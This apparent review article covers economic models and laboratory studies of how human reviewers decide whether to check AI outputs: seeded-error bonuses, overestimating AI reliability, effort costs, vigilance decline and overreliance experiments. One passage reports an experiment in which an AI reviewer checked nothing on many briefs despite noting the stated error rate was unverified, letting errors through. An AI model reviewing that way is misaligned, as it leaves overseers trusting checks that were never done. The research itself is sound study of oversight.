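Even at a steady price of $1.24, a check isn't always worth buying. At an error rate of 0.1%, a check saves the agency $1.60, so it is just about worth the price. At 0.01%, it saves 16 cents, so the agency should stop paying for checks even though it can still get them.

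The scheme depends on reviewers being unable to recognise the seeded errors without checking. If they can, they will work hard on those and accept everything else. Yin and colleagues show that partial recognition is less damaging, because the incentive to check depends on how likely the reviewer thinks it is that the current item contains a seeded error. They recommend reusing real mistakes that the AI made in the past and that people have since corrected, since nothing distinguishes these from new ones. Deliberately altering outputs is easier on a large scale, but the alterations have to look natural. For numerical answers, a careful reviewer may reasonably accept a change that is too small, and a careless one will notice a change that is too big.

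The employer also needs to know the right answers and control what the AI shows the reviewer, or find real tasks on which the AI fails. The reviewer must know about the bonus and believe that seeded errors are common enough to be worth looking for. The formula assumes that the effort that catches seeded errors would also catch real ones. For example, a clerk who earns bonuses for catching wrong dates might become very good at checking dates but never check the passengers' names.

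Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only on simulated reviewers. One test used a Pew survey to estimate public approval of the candidates' messages after the 2020 US election. Combined with a method for choosing which items to label, the scheme reached a given precision with about 80% less money than the alternatives, and with about 70% less on a protein dataset. At first, the simulated reviewers responded to bonuses as the theory predicts. The scheme still beat the alternatives when they responded only 25% to 75% as strongly, but none of these tests measured how strongly real reviewers would respond.

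### When reviewers misjudge the AI

The reviewers in these models know exactly how often the AI is wrong. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, drop that assumption and also remove the conflict over pay. Their worker earns a reward for each successful project and has a fixed number of hours. Each project takes a set-up time t₀, after which the AI attempts it and the worker reviews the result for a time t. The AI succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−αs), where s is its scale and α measures how well scale translates into success on the task. Review rescues a failed attempt with probability 1 − exp(−t). The worker chooses t to maximise the number of successful projects per hour:

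(1 − exp(−αs − t)) / (t + t₀)

A longer review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. A worker who overestimates α cuts reviews too much. For example, suppose set-up takes an hour and the worker has a 40-hour week. The model gives these results:

| AI's true success rate | Worker's estimate | Worker's time per project after set-up | Successful projects per week |
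|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 69 minutes | 12.7 |
| 11% | 29% | 37 minutes | 12.8 |
| 20% | 50% | None | 8.0 |
| 20% | 20% | 49 minutes | 14.2 |
| 50% | 20% | 49 minutes | 17.2 |
| 50% | 50% | None | 20.0 |

When the AI's success rate rises from 11% to 20%, a worker who overestimates it this much produces fewer successes than before, and fewer than with no AI at all. Qi and Wang prove that this scaling paradox occurs whenever the worker's overestimate exceeds a threshold that depends on the set-up time. If the worker underestimates the AI, improvements still help, but more slowly.

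Even workers with accurate beliefs about the AI review less than the firm would like, because the firm pays for each use and they don't. Overestimating the AI widens this gap. Mild underestimation can narrow it, so correcting an overly sceptical worker sometimes reduces profit. Qi and Wang consider two remedies: giving workers accurate information about the AI, and charging them part of its cost so that they attempt fewer projects and review each one more carefully.

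### When attention costs more the more it reveals

Rational-inattention models assume that people choose what to find out, and that removing more uncertainty takes more attention. The standard measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, which is highest when every possibility is equally likely and zero when the answer is certain. Raising confidence that a booking is correct from 50% to 99% therefore takes more attention than raising it from 98% to 99%.

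Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt used such a model to study a person who receives a machine's prediction before deciding how hard to think, then chooses between two actions in a world with two possible states. They found that the prediction never makes decisions worse on average. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) extends this result to any number of actions and a wide range of attention costs, provided there are only two states.

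Suppose a reviewer keeps investigating a booking until the chance that it is wrong falls to 2% or rises to 90%. If the AI's advice leaves that chance between those two levels, the reviewer continues to the same stopping points as they would without it. If the advice pushes the chance past one of them, the reviewer is already more certain than an investigation would have made them. Either way, the decision is at least as well informed as it would have been without the advice.

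With three states, advice can make decisions worse. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient who has a 30% chance of being low-risk, a 60% chance of having a condition that makes treatment harmful, and a 10% chance of being severely ill. Treatment is worth 1, −3 and 3 respectively, and no treatment is worth 0. Without AI, the doctor investigates, and in the model's solution the decisions are worth 0.36 on average, at an attention cost of 0.24.

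Now suppose an AI tells the doctor with certainty whether the patient is severely ill. The doctor treats every severely ill patient without investigating. For the rest, the possible gain from finding the low-risk patients is too small to justify the effort, so the doctor treats none of them. The decisions are now worth 0.30, less than before, even though the AI was never wrong. The doctor is still better off, with a net value of 0.30 instead of 0.12, because the doctor no longer spends effort investigating.

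Chen and colleagues call this shutdown. They find a different problem in classification tasks with at least four categories and unequal stakes, where advice can draw attention away from a high-stakes distinction and towards a less important one. They also show that whenever some advice can do harm, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them.

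The two-state guarantee may not apply to approving a booking, because the clerk cares whether a wrong booking has a misspelled street name or is for the wrong week. The guarantee also assumes that people know how reliable the advice is. Qi and Wang's overconfident worker doesn't know this, which is why AI can leave that worker worse off than no AI even when each attempt either succeeds or fails.

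### The break-even error rate in *Counting the Bandages*

*Counting the Bandages* measures everything in minutes and asks when a check pays for itself once we count the costs to everyone. Finding an error that is there takes κ minutes on average, fixing it takes R minutes, and an error that gets through costs c minutes later on. The break-even error rate is

κ / (c − R)

If finding an error takes 5 minutes, fixing it takes 10 and missing it loses 600, the break-even error rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. This uses the same formula as the checking threshold in the clerk's example, but with the full loss from an error instead of the clerk's personal stake.

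A reviewer who wants to show with 95% confidence that an AI's error rate is below 0.85% before they stop checking its drafts would need to check 352 of them and find no errors.

The paper advises erring toward overestimating the AI's error rate because underestimating it can lose more time. A worker who thinks the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it really does can lose 33.5 minutes per task, after counting the time saved on checking, while one who thinks it makes ten times as many loses 7 minutes.

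The paper tests some of these predictions on AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from Anthropic, reviewed short financial briefs containing nine figures each and could look up the source of any figure. Some briefs had one seeded error. Under the prompt's terms, each lookup took 3 minutes and a missed error wasted 10 hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

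The model mostly checked everything or nothing. When the prompt gave a true error rate of 2%, it made no lookups in three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above it did so in all of them. On drafts with a 30% error rate, when the prompt said the rate was 3%, the model made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

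These results are not evidence about people, because the prompt stated the costs and the model did the arithmetic, whereas nobody gives human reviewers a figure for a minute of their own attention. But the experiment does distinguish failing to look up a line that exposed the error from looking one up and failing to notice the error. The model corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up such a line, and all 16 missed errors came from reviews where it hadn't.

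### Professional duty and liability

All of these models assume that reviewers optimise, and the models of pay also assume that reviewers care only about money and effort. Experiments that pay people to check can test whether effort responds to incentives. *When Thinking Pays Off* attributes much of people's overreliance on AI to badly aligned pay.

The assumption that reviewers care only about money is harder to defend for a radiologist or a lawyer. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary, professional norms alone are not enough to sustain attention when AI rarely fails. Whether the theory implies this depends on what the norm is about. If clerks care about customers getting the wrong dates, that concern is already part of their personal stake and, like a bonus, gives them less reason to check as errors get rarer.

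A clerk might instead mind signing something unread, whether or not it is correct. If that discomfort is worth 60 cents and a check costs 50 cents of effort, the clerk checks every booking, even with a nearly perfect AI, and the paradox doesn't arise. But if a long shift doubles the effort cost to $1, the same clerk stops checking when errors are rare. The models of pay leave out this sense of duty, so we can't learn from them how common it is or how long it lasts.

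Legal liability resembles the fine in the travel example. Qi and Wang mention *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which a US federal court sanctioned an attorney who had submitted case citations invented by an AI. A large potential penalty can keep reviewers checking without large bonuses, but its effect depends on how likely they think an error is to occur and be discovered. The penalty also can't exceed what the reviewer can pay, and insurance may weaken its effect further.

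Making the reviewer liable also affects the company that builds the AI. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) studies how to divide liability when a manufacturer decides how many situations the AI can handle alone and leaves the rest to a human operator. A related model, *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, allows for users who overestimate the AI's accuracy. These users also underestimate their chance of being held liable, so the threat of a penalty affects them least, even though they have the greatest need to check.

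## Laboratory evidence on mental effort without AI

In the travel clerk example, the 50-cent value for the effort of one check was invented. Psychologists have measured such values in the laboratory by finding out how much money people give up to avoid thinking hard.

### Measuring the price of effort

In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) based their measure on a memory task called the n-back. Letters appear on a screen one at a time, and the person presses a button to say whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. In the 1-back, the person compares each letter with the one just before it, while in the 4-back they have to hold the last four letters in mind and update them whenever a new one appears. Harder levels take more effort, but a run lasts the same time at every level.

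In the main experiment, 25 adults aged 18 to 30 practised six levels, and 25 adults aged 63 to 88 practised four. They then chose between doing the 1-back again for $1 and doing a harder level for $2. The offer for the 1-back went up by 50 cents if they chose the harder level and down by 50 cents if they chose the 1-back. Each later change was half the size of the one before. After six choices, the offer was close to the person's indifference point, where the two options are equally attractive.

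For example, someone choosing between $2 for the 3-back and a smaller amount for the 1-back might turn down $1.00 for the 1-back, accept $1.50, turn down $1.25, accept $1.38 and $1.31, and turn down $1.28. The offer ends at about $1.30, so this person would give up about 70 cents to avoid the extra effort of the 3-back, and values the $2 for doing it at about 65% of its face value.

The experimenters picked one of each person's choices at random, and the person did that task four more times for the chosen pay. The pay depended on keeping up the effort, not on getting the answers right, so people had no reason to avoid a hard level for fear of failing and losing the money.

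On average, the younger adults gave up $1.02 to do the 1-back instead of the 4-back, and the older adults gave up $1.60. The amount rose steadily with difficulty. After Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for speed and accuracy, each extra level still took about 26 cents off the value of the $2 offer for younger adults and 42 cents for older adults. Older adults did about as well on the 3-back as younger adults did on the 4-back, but still valued the offer less. Differences in income didn't explain the gap.

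People also differed greatly within each age group, with some always choosing the easier level and others always choosing the harder one. People who scored higher on the Need for Cognition scale, a questionnaire about how much someone enjoys demanding thought, tended to discount less, but the scale explained only 10% of the variation.

If the same holds for review, the effort cost of a check should depend on how much the reviewer has to keep in mind at once. Comparing a booking with a single email is a bit like the 1-back, while comparing it with a long thread in which the customer changes the dates twice is more like the 4-back. Showing the final dates next to the booking should lower the effort cost, even for a clerk who could have worked them out from the thread.

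A second experiment, with 33 new participants, raises a problem for the checking threshold, which treats the effort cost as a fixed sum. The effort of the 3-back reduced the value of a $1 offer by 40 cents and the value of a $5 offer by $1.93. If the cost of a check also grew in proportion to the stake, doubling the clerk's stake would double both sides of the inequality, and the clerk would check no more often. However, participants may have judged the two offers by their ratio, which is easy when both are on the screen, whereas a clerk deciding whether to open an email doesn't have two prices to compare. The proportion lost was also slightly smaller for the larger offers, so higher stakes should still have some effect.

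### Avoiding effort that nobody mentions

In the discounting task, experimenters ask people directly what effort is worth to them. In 2010, Kool and colleagues published a less direct test, the demand selection task. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* (Mækelæ, Klevjer and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which people repeatedly choose between two coloured balls, each of which produces a number. If the number is blue, they say whether it is higher or lower than 5, and if it is yellow, whether it is odd or even. The rule switches between trials 90% of the time with one ball and 10% of the time with the other. The experimenters don't mention this difference or pay more for either ball. They tell people to try both and to stay with one if they develop a preference.

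On average, people favor the ball with fewer switches. Westbrook and colleagues note that in this line of research, people avoided frequent switching even when experimenters controlled for task time and number of errors. Some participants work out how the balls differ, and some evidence suggests that they avoid the demanding one more than those who don't.

This fits the idea that a reviewer can drift into accepting outputs without deciding to. It also suggests that reviewers given a choice will tend to pick the items that are easier to judge. If several clerks share a queue of bookings, the complicated ones may wait longest or go to clerks who are too tired to refuse them.

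### When effort makes a difference to the reward

Under the expected value of control model, a larger reward should increase effort only if effort affects whether the person gets it. Frömer and colleagues tested this with the colour-naming Stroop task. Before each word, a picture showed participants whether the reward was 10 cents or $1 and whether getting it depended on their performance. On high-efficacy trials, a fast and correct answer always earned the reward. On low-efficacy trials, the computer gave rewards at random, about as often as the person had recently been earning them, so both kinds of trial paid about equally well.

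In the first study, with 21 people, the higher reward sped up correct answers by about 10 milliseconds and high efficacy sped them up by about 15. In the second, with 44 people, the gains were 5 and 6 milliseconds. The second study also found a clear interaction between reward and efficacy, with the larger reward speeding people up by roughly 10 milliseconds when performance counted and by almost nothing when it didn't. The first study found a similar pattern, but it wasn't statistically significant. A third study, with 35 people and four levels each of reward and efficacy, found the interaction again. People did not go faster by making more mistakes.

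These effects are consistent with the theory but small. Correct answers in the second study took about 650 milliseconds on average, so a tenfold increase in reward made them about 1.5% faster, even when the reward depended on performance.

The participants also kept working fairly hard when they knew their performance made no difference to the reward. If the reward were their only motive, the formula would predict no effort. Frömer and colleagues suggest that people may dislike making mistakes, or may have learned from life that effort usually pays. The two kinds of trial were also mixed together, so staying focused might have been easier than relaxing and refocusing every few seconds. A reviewer who thinks checking is pointless might therefore keep doing it for a while, but this last explanation wouldn't apply after months without finding an error, because there would be no useful checks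 mixed in with the useless ones.

In these experiments, low efficacy meant that the reward didn't depend on how well people did, just as a flat wage doesn't depend on how many errors a reviewer catches. Reviewers can also have low efficacy because they can't recognise the error. The experiments didn't test this, since the participants could all name colours.

### Rewards bring speed and penalties bring caution

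Trying harder can mean working faster or working more carefully. In *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, Leng, Yee and colleagues (2021) had 32 people do the Stroop task in bursts of 8 to 12 seconds, answering as many words as they liked. Each correct answer earned 1 or 10 cents, and each mistake cost 1 or 10 cents. Larger rewards made people answer faster with about the same accuracy, while larger penalties made them answer more slowly and make fewer mistakes. The results were the same in a second study with 65 people.

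Leng and colleagues explain this with a model in which people gather evidence about the right answer until they have enough to respond. They can pay closer attention, which brings the evidence in faster, or they can wait for more evidence before responding. The model assumes that they choose the combination that maximises

[R × (1 − ER) − P × ER] / T − E × v²

R is the reward for a correct answer, P is the penalty for a mistake, and ER is the share of answers that are wrong. T is the time each answer takes, v is how fast the evidence comes in, and E sets the cost of attention. A higher R makes every second more valuable, which favors concentrating harder and answering sooner, while a higher P favors waiting. Without the effort-cost term, the best strategy would always be to concentrate as hard as possible, and the model couldn't explain why people hold back.

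Yee, Prater Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment*, had 94 people do the same sort of task in a brain scanner. Penalties again made them slower and more accurate. Rewards again made them faster, but this time also somewhat less accurate. Participants rated themselves about equally motivated whether the reward, the penalty or both were large, although they behaved quite differently in each case.

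A reviewer who honestly reports being highly motivated may simply be working faster. This is a particular risk when the AI is reliable and the reviewer earns a bonus for every correct decision, because accepting everything is then quick and nearly always right. A penalty for missed errors seems more likely to encourage care. But reviewers, unlike people naming colours, can avoid the penalty by rejecting anything that looks doubtful, which takes no more checking than accepting it.

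### Why people miss more as time passes

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In the task he devised, as Hemmerich and colleagues describe it, people watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported the occasional double jump. Over a two-hour watch, they missed many more jumps after the first half hour, and their performance then declined more slowly. Researchers have argued about the cause of this decline, called the vigilance decrement, ever since.

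According to depletion theories, attention uses up a limited resource that only rest restores. Performance often falls faster when the task is harder or people are short of sleep, which supports this view. According to opportunity-cost theories, the capacity is still there, but people gradually stop thinking it is worth using on the task. According to mind-wandering theories, monotony lets attention drift to people's own thoughts, and people do report more of these as a task goes on. The opportunity-cost and mind-wandering theories are easy to combine, because daydreaming may be the best alternative available to someone who has to stay at a screen.

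The right remedy depends on why reviewers' attention lapses. If it runs out, they need breaks, and raising the stakes will at best make them use it up faster. If it shifts to other things, making the work more worthwhile could bring it back.

Ego depletion is a broader version of the depletion idea, in which all acts of self-control draw on the same resource. In a typical experiment, people do something that requires self-control, such as suppressing a habit, and then do an unrelated task, on which the theory predicts they will perform worse. The large replications that Paap summarises found very little of this effect. The first task in these experiments usually takes minutes, so the results don't rule out that reviewers tire over a working day.

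In effort-cost models, fatigue can also increase the reward people require for the same effort. The direct test is to give people the discounting task before and after hours of demanding work and see whether they ask for more money. Performance provides less direct evidence. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016) describes a study by Hopstaken and colleagues in which people got worse at a task over two hours and their pupils responded to it less. Both measures recovered when the experimenters then offered an incentive. This makes sense if the participants had come to require a larger reward and the incentive provided it. It's harder to explain if they had become unable to do better. The recovery doesn't show how much the required reward had increased or how long the participants could have kept going.

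Esterman and colleagues tested whether money could prevent the decline. Photographs faded into one another every 0.8 seconds for ten minutes. People had to press a button for city scenes, which made up 90% of the pictures, but not for mountains. They started with $18. In one version, they lost 25 cents each time they pressed for a mountain. In the other, they lost the whole $18 if they pressed for one particular mountain, which would appear with a green border. The experimenters said this mountain could appear at any time, but it always appeared after the ten minutes were over.

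The table gives the average change per minute in d′, a measure of how well people told mountains from cities. Each experiment had 18 participants, but Esterman and colleagues excluded one person from Experiment 1b as an outlier.

| Experiment | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Small losses: −0.08 | One large loss: −0.01 (not significant) |
| 1b | One large loss: −0.11 | Small losses: −0.07 |
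| 2 | No money at stake: −0.11 | One large loss: −0.003 (not significant) |
| 3 | One large loss: −0.03 (not significant) | One large loss: +0.02 (not significant) |

A drop of 0.1 a minute is substantial because average scores in the last two experiments were between 2.9 and 3.8. The prospect of one large loss prevented a significant decline in four of five runs, including all three in which people had already practised the task for ten minutes.

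Esterman and colleagues favour an opportunity-cost explanation. In the small-loss version, less of the $18 remains at stake as time passes, so other thoughts become relatively more attractive. In the large-loss version, the full $18 stays at stake until the marked mountain appears. But each mountain in the small-loss version was still worth 25 cents even in the last minute, so someone who considered each picture separately would have had no reason to ease off. And if people in the large-loss version knew that the marked mountain was still to come, they may have thought it more likely with every minute, so the stakes may have risen and masked some real depletion.

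The experiments suggest that one potential disaster may hold reviewers' attention better than many small errors that add up to the same loss. However, the participants knew that the marked mountain was coming and that they would see at once if they got it wrong. A clerk who misses the one disastrous booking of the year may not find out until the customers are at the airport.

Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, tried to prevent the decline without offering money. In a nine-minute task, 595 students pressed a key whenever a 0 flashed up among Ds and backward Ds. They had a ten-second break after every block of 90 characters, during which about half of them saw an accuracy score for the block they had just finished. The ability to pick out the 0s fell by 0.60 standard deviations between the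 first and last blocks among students who got no score, but didn't fall among those who got one.

Part of this difference came from an improvement right after the first score appeared. From the second block onwards, both groups got worse, by 0.27 standard deviations with feedback and 0.50 without. In a second experiment, with 99 students over 18 minutes, the declines were 0.40 with feedback and 1.09 without. Both groups had the same breaks, so it is difficult to see how seeing a score could have restored a depleted resource.

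Robison and colleagues found no benefit from feedback in a third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university. Looking for a reason, they found that feedback had helped students with low scores on reasoning tests most and those with the highest scores hardly at all. The students in the third experiment had scored more than a standard deviation higher on these tests than those in the first. This difference could plausibly explain the result, but Robison and colleagues proposed the explanation after seeing the data, and the two groups of students could have differed in other ways.

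Feedback didn't seem to work by increasing motivation. In the third experiment, students' ratings of their motivation fell by similar amounts with and without it. Robison and colleagues think that people may not notice their own performance slipping, and that a score makes them aware of it. In older studies they mention, made-up scores also helped, and so did asking people to rate their own performance. If self-rating also works in AI review, employers could easily ask reviewers now and then how well they think they are doing, without needing to know the right answers.

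Some of the decline may come from people becoming less willing to report a target rather than less able to detect it. Hemmerich and colleagues report that this willingness often falls over time, and some researchers think this accounts for much of the decline. A tired reviewer might still notice that a date looks odd but not flag it.

*Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026), an editorial introducing a collection of recent studies, concludes that no single theory explains the decrement. Two of the studies it describes found that when people were more motivated and interested, their minds wandered less over time, or they turned less to other media, and their performance held up better. These findings and the results on money and feedback make it unlikely that depletion fully explains the decrement, but they don't show that attention can last indefinitely if someone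 cares enough.

### People who prefer harder work

Westbrook and colleagues never offered participants a harder task for less money, so their method couldn't detect anyone who would have chosen one. Zerna, Scheffel and colleagues (2023), in *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load*, removed this restriction. They first asked 116 people which of two n-back levels they would rather do for the same pay, and then adjusted the offer for the preferred level. Seventy-one people clearly preferred the 1-back, 40 preferred a harder level, including 13 who preferred the 4-back, and five had no clear favourite.

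About 22% of participants said they had chosen mainly for the challenge, and 11% to avoid boredom. But no money was at stake, because the experimenters didn't pay out the amounts on the screen. People who enjoy a challenge for a few minutes also may not enjoy it the four-hundredth time. Still, a model in which all extra thinking is unpleasant is wrong for some people, and a very easy reviewing job could be more of a problem for them than a hard one.

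In six studies with 663 people in total, Mækelæ and colleagues compared the discounting task, the demand selection task and a set of reasoning problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. None of the three predicted either of the others, and the correlation between the discounting and demand selection tasks was only 0.06. These results suggest that testing applicants for reviewing jobs and hiring those who mind effort least wouldn't work well.

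Unreliable measurement alone doesn't explain this. When people repeated the tasks on another day, their two scores correlated at about 0.80 for discounting and 0.54 for demand selection. If both tasks measured the same trait this reliably, their scores should correlate at about 0.66. The tasks probably measure different things. For example, people doing the demand selection task have to discover which ball takes less effort, while the discounting task shows them an explicit price.

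The Need for Cognition scale is a poor substitute for measuring discounting directly, because its correlation with discounting across the studies was only 0.17, which amounts to about 3% of the variation. In Zerna and colleagues' study, the planned test found no significant link between scores on the scale and how people valued the easier levels of the n-back task. In an exploratory analysis, however, people with higher scores valued the 4-back more and the 1-back less.

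Someone who dislikes the n-back, a working-memory task, may not mind reading contracts. This matters for hiring, and it also means that anyone predicting lapses from effort costs will probably have to measure the effort cost of the particular check.

### What carries over to AI review

All of these tasks were short and simple, and most put only a few dollars at stake. AI review differs from them in some ways that could increase effort and in others that could reduce it.

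The discounting task keeps time constant to measure effort alone. In real review, accepting an output usually also saves time, so the temptation to skip a check is probably stronger than these prices imply. People doing the Stroop task have to respond to every word, so lower effort shows up as slower responses or more mistakes. A reviewer can skip the check altogether, so we can't convert a gain of 10 milliseconds into a number of extra bookings checked.

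Vigilance experiments are closest to jobs in which someone watches a stream of events for rare problems, such as monitoring an AI agent's actions as they scroll past. They are a worse model of checking a summary against a lease, because the reviewer has to open the lease to notice a discrepancy, whereas the target in a vigilance task, such as a 0 among Ds, is already on the screen.

Laboratory tasks also impose a fast pace, often about one item a second. Hemmerich and colleagues report that people do better when they control the pace, which many reviewers can do. They also discuss Hancock's argument that the vigilance decrement results largely from forcing people to keep watch in artificial conditions, but reply that performance also declines in realistic studies of automated driving and in military monitoring. Higher stakes may still protect some professionals from this decline, as in the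 mammogram study in which detection held steady.

Finally, in many of these experiments, the experimenters told participants what was at stake and whether their effort mattered. Reviewers have to work this out from experience, and a good AI gives them little evidence. Targets made up 10% of the pictures in Esterman and colleagues' experiments and 17% of the characters in Robison and colleagues'. Reviewers would keep finding reasons to check an AI that made errors that often.

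## Experiments on stakes, the cost of checking and the visibility of errors

The clerk at the travel agency checks a booking when p × d × V > c, where p is the error rate the clerk expects, d is how effective a check is, V is the clerk's stake and c is the effort of checking. Several experiments have changed one or more of these terms while people worked with an AI. Most recorded only people's answers, so the experimenters could only infer that someone who accepted a wrong suggestion hadn't checked it.

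### Mazes that are easy or hard to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) did much to develop the idea that overreliance results from weighing effort against benefit. Other researchers had blamed overreliance on cognitive biases or misplaced trust, partly because showing people an explanation of the AI's answer usually didn't reduce it. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking those explanations took about as much work as doing the task. For example, if an AI estimates the calories in a meal from a photo, its estimates for each ingredient don't help much, because each one is as hard to judge as the total.

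They tested this with mazes. People recruited online saw a maze with four exits and had to say which one led out. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions it also showed its route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. Participants could check a suggestion by solving the maze themselves or, when the route was shown, by looking for a crossed wall. They practised with feedback and then did the main set of mazes without it. The measure of overreliance was the share of wrong suggestions they accepted.

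The first study had 340 participants and used mazes of 10 × 10 (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) and 50 × 50 (hard) squares. When the AI showed no route, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the route reduced overreliance on the AI in hard mazes but made no clear difference in easy or medium ones. This mostly matches the predictions of Vasconcelos and colleagues, who expected the route to help with medium and hard mazes but to save little work on easy ones, which people can solve at a glance.

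Another 170 people got the route in words ("left, up, right" and so on) instead of as a line. The words contained the same information but took more work to use. These people accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the line, on both medium and hard mazes, and about as many as people who saw no route at all.

These results fit the threshold because larger mazes and wordier routes raise c. But the larger mazes and wordier routes probably also lower d, because people make more mistakes when they trace a long path. Vasconcelos and colleagues had six people try the mazes beforehand, and kept an easy maze only if all six solved it and a larger one only if at least one failed. A participant who accepted the wrong exit from a hard maze may have spent two minutes trying to check it and got lost, but the answers don't distinguish this person from someone who never tried.

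Vasconcelos and colleagues measured the effort in credits, using the effort discounting method that Westbrook and colleagues had used with memory tasks. They had 76 people choose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing one that also showed the route for fewer credits. People gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for a written one, and about 17 more for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in an easy one. At the study's exchange rate for medium mazes, 19 credits were worth about two cents.

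This isn't a pure measure of effort. Unlike the people in Westbrook and colleagues' experiments, participants earned bonuses for correct answers, so they may have wanted the highlighted route partly because it improved their chances of a bonus.

A change in pay is a cleaner test of whether people choose how much to check, because it raises V without making the maze easier. In another study, 114 people did half their hard mazes for 1 cent per right answer and the other half for 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the 50-cent rate, as the threshold predicts. If they believed the AI was wrong a fifth of the time, as it had been in practice, a check that always found the right exit was worth 0.2 cents at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one.

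Vasconcelos and colleagues again inferred checking from participants' answers, but inability is a less likely explanation here because the same people did equally hard mazes at both bonus rates. The experiment is limited evidence about ordinary pay rises, because few employers could multiply a reviewer's bonus by fifty, and participants who had experienced both rates may have reacted to the contrast between them.

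### An assistant that is secretly wrong half the time

Mazes are unusual because anyone patient enough can check the answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer that people often give without noticing the mistake. In a puzzle of the same style, a mug and a spoon cost $11 together, and the mug costs $10 more than the spoon. Most people think of $1 as the price of the spoon, but the answer is 50 cents.

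Participants could ask a chatbot built into the survey for help, but didn't have to follow its advice. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short, confident explanation either way.

The first study took place in a laboratory with 359 people, about a third of whom had no chatbot. The others consulted it on just over half the puzzles. After consulting it, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8%. The table gives the share of puzzles people answered correctly in this study and in a later one that added pay and feedback. The columns for right and wrong advice include puzzles on which people had the chatbot but didn't use it.

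| Study | No chatbot | Chatbot gives right answers | Chatbot gives wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory study | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Later study, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Later study, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 79.8% figure probably makes people look more careless than they were. More than half of the answers people gave without a chatbot were wrong, and the puzzles are designed to prompt a particular mistake, which is the answer the chatbot gave. Someone who followed wrong advice may have thought about the puzzle and agreed. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better guide. If the chatbot had no effect on puzzles where people didn't use it, the drop means that on about 27% of the puzzles where they asked for advice, wrong advice led them to give a wrong answer when they would otherwise have been right.

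Accepting every answer was also a reasonable strategy in this experiment. About half of the chatbot's answers were right, so someone who always copied them would have scored about 50%, slightly better than people did on their own, with much less work. In terms of the threshold, p was high but d was low, because many people couldn't have solved the puzzle even if they had tried.

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender" and argue that it involves more than saving effort. They say a fluent, confident answer seems authoritative and prevents the doubt that would normally make someone think again. People with the chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without it (77% against 65%), even though half of its advice was wrong. The threshold can account for this with a low value of p, meaning that people didn't check because they didn't suspect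 an error. People who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed it less often. The experiment didn't measure effort costs, so we can't tell from it how much they contributed.

### Time pressure

In the next study, 485 people could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. A deadline makes the time spent on a check more valuable and leaves less time for the check to succeed. Both effects should lead people to accept more wrong answers.

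The deadline made the puzzles harder. On the one puzzle without a chatbot, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people didn't consult the chatbot more often, and when they did, they followed wrong advice about as often with the deadline (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

Under time pressure, however, people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer were less likely to find the right one. Shaw and Nave analyzed all the puzzles with wrong advice across the three studies. The share people corrected fell by about 12 percentage points under time pressure, to 6%, while the share on which they rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points, to 14%. So the deadline seems to have affected whether checks succeeded more than whether people tried to check. This is more consistent with a fall in d than with a choice to check less, although Shaw and Nave again had to infer checking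 from the answers.

### Pay and feedback together

The third study recruited 450 participants online. About half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. The others got neither bonuses nor feedback. Among people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer from it, 42.3% of those with bonuses and feedback rejected the answer, against 20.0% of those without. The group with bonuses and feedback also followed the chatbot's right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they weren't just more suspicious of everything.

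This is a large improvement, but Shaw and Nave changed pay and feedback together, so we can't tell how much either contributed. Pay raises V. Feedback raises p for someone who assumed the chatbot was reliable, because it reveals the first wrong answer they copy. It may also raise d by showing people that the puzzles are harder than they look. Separating these effects would take two more groups, one with only pay and one with only feedback.

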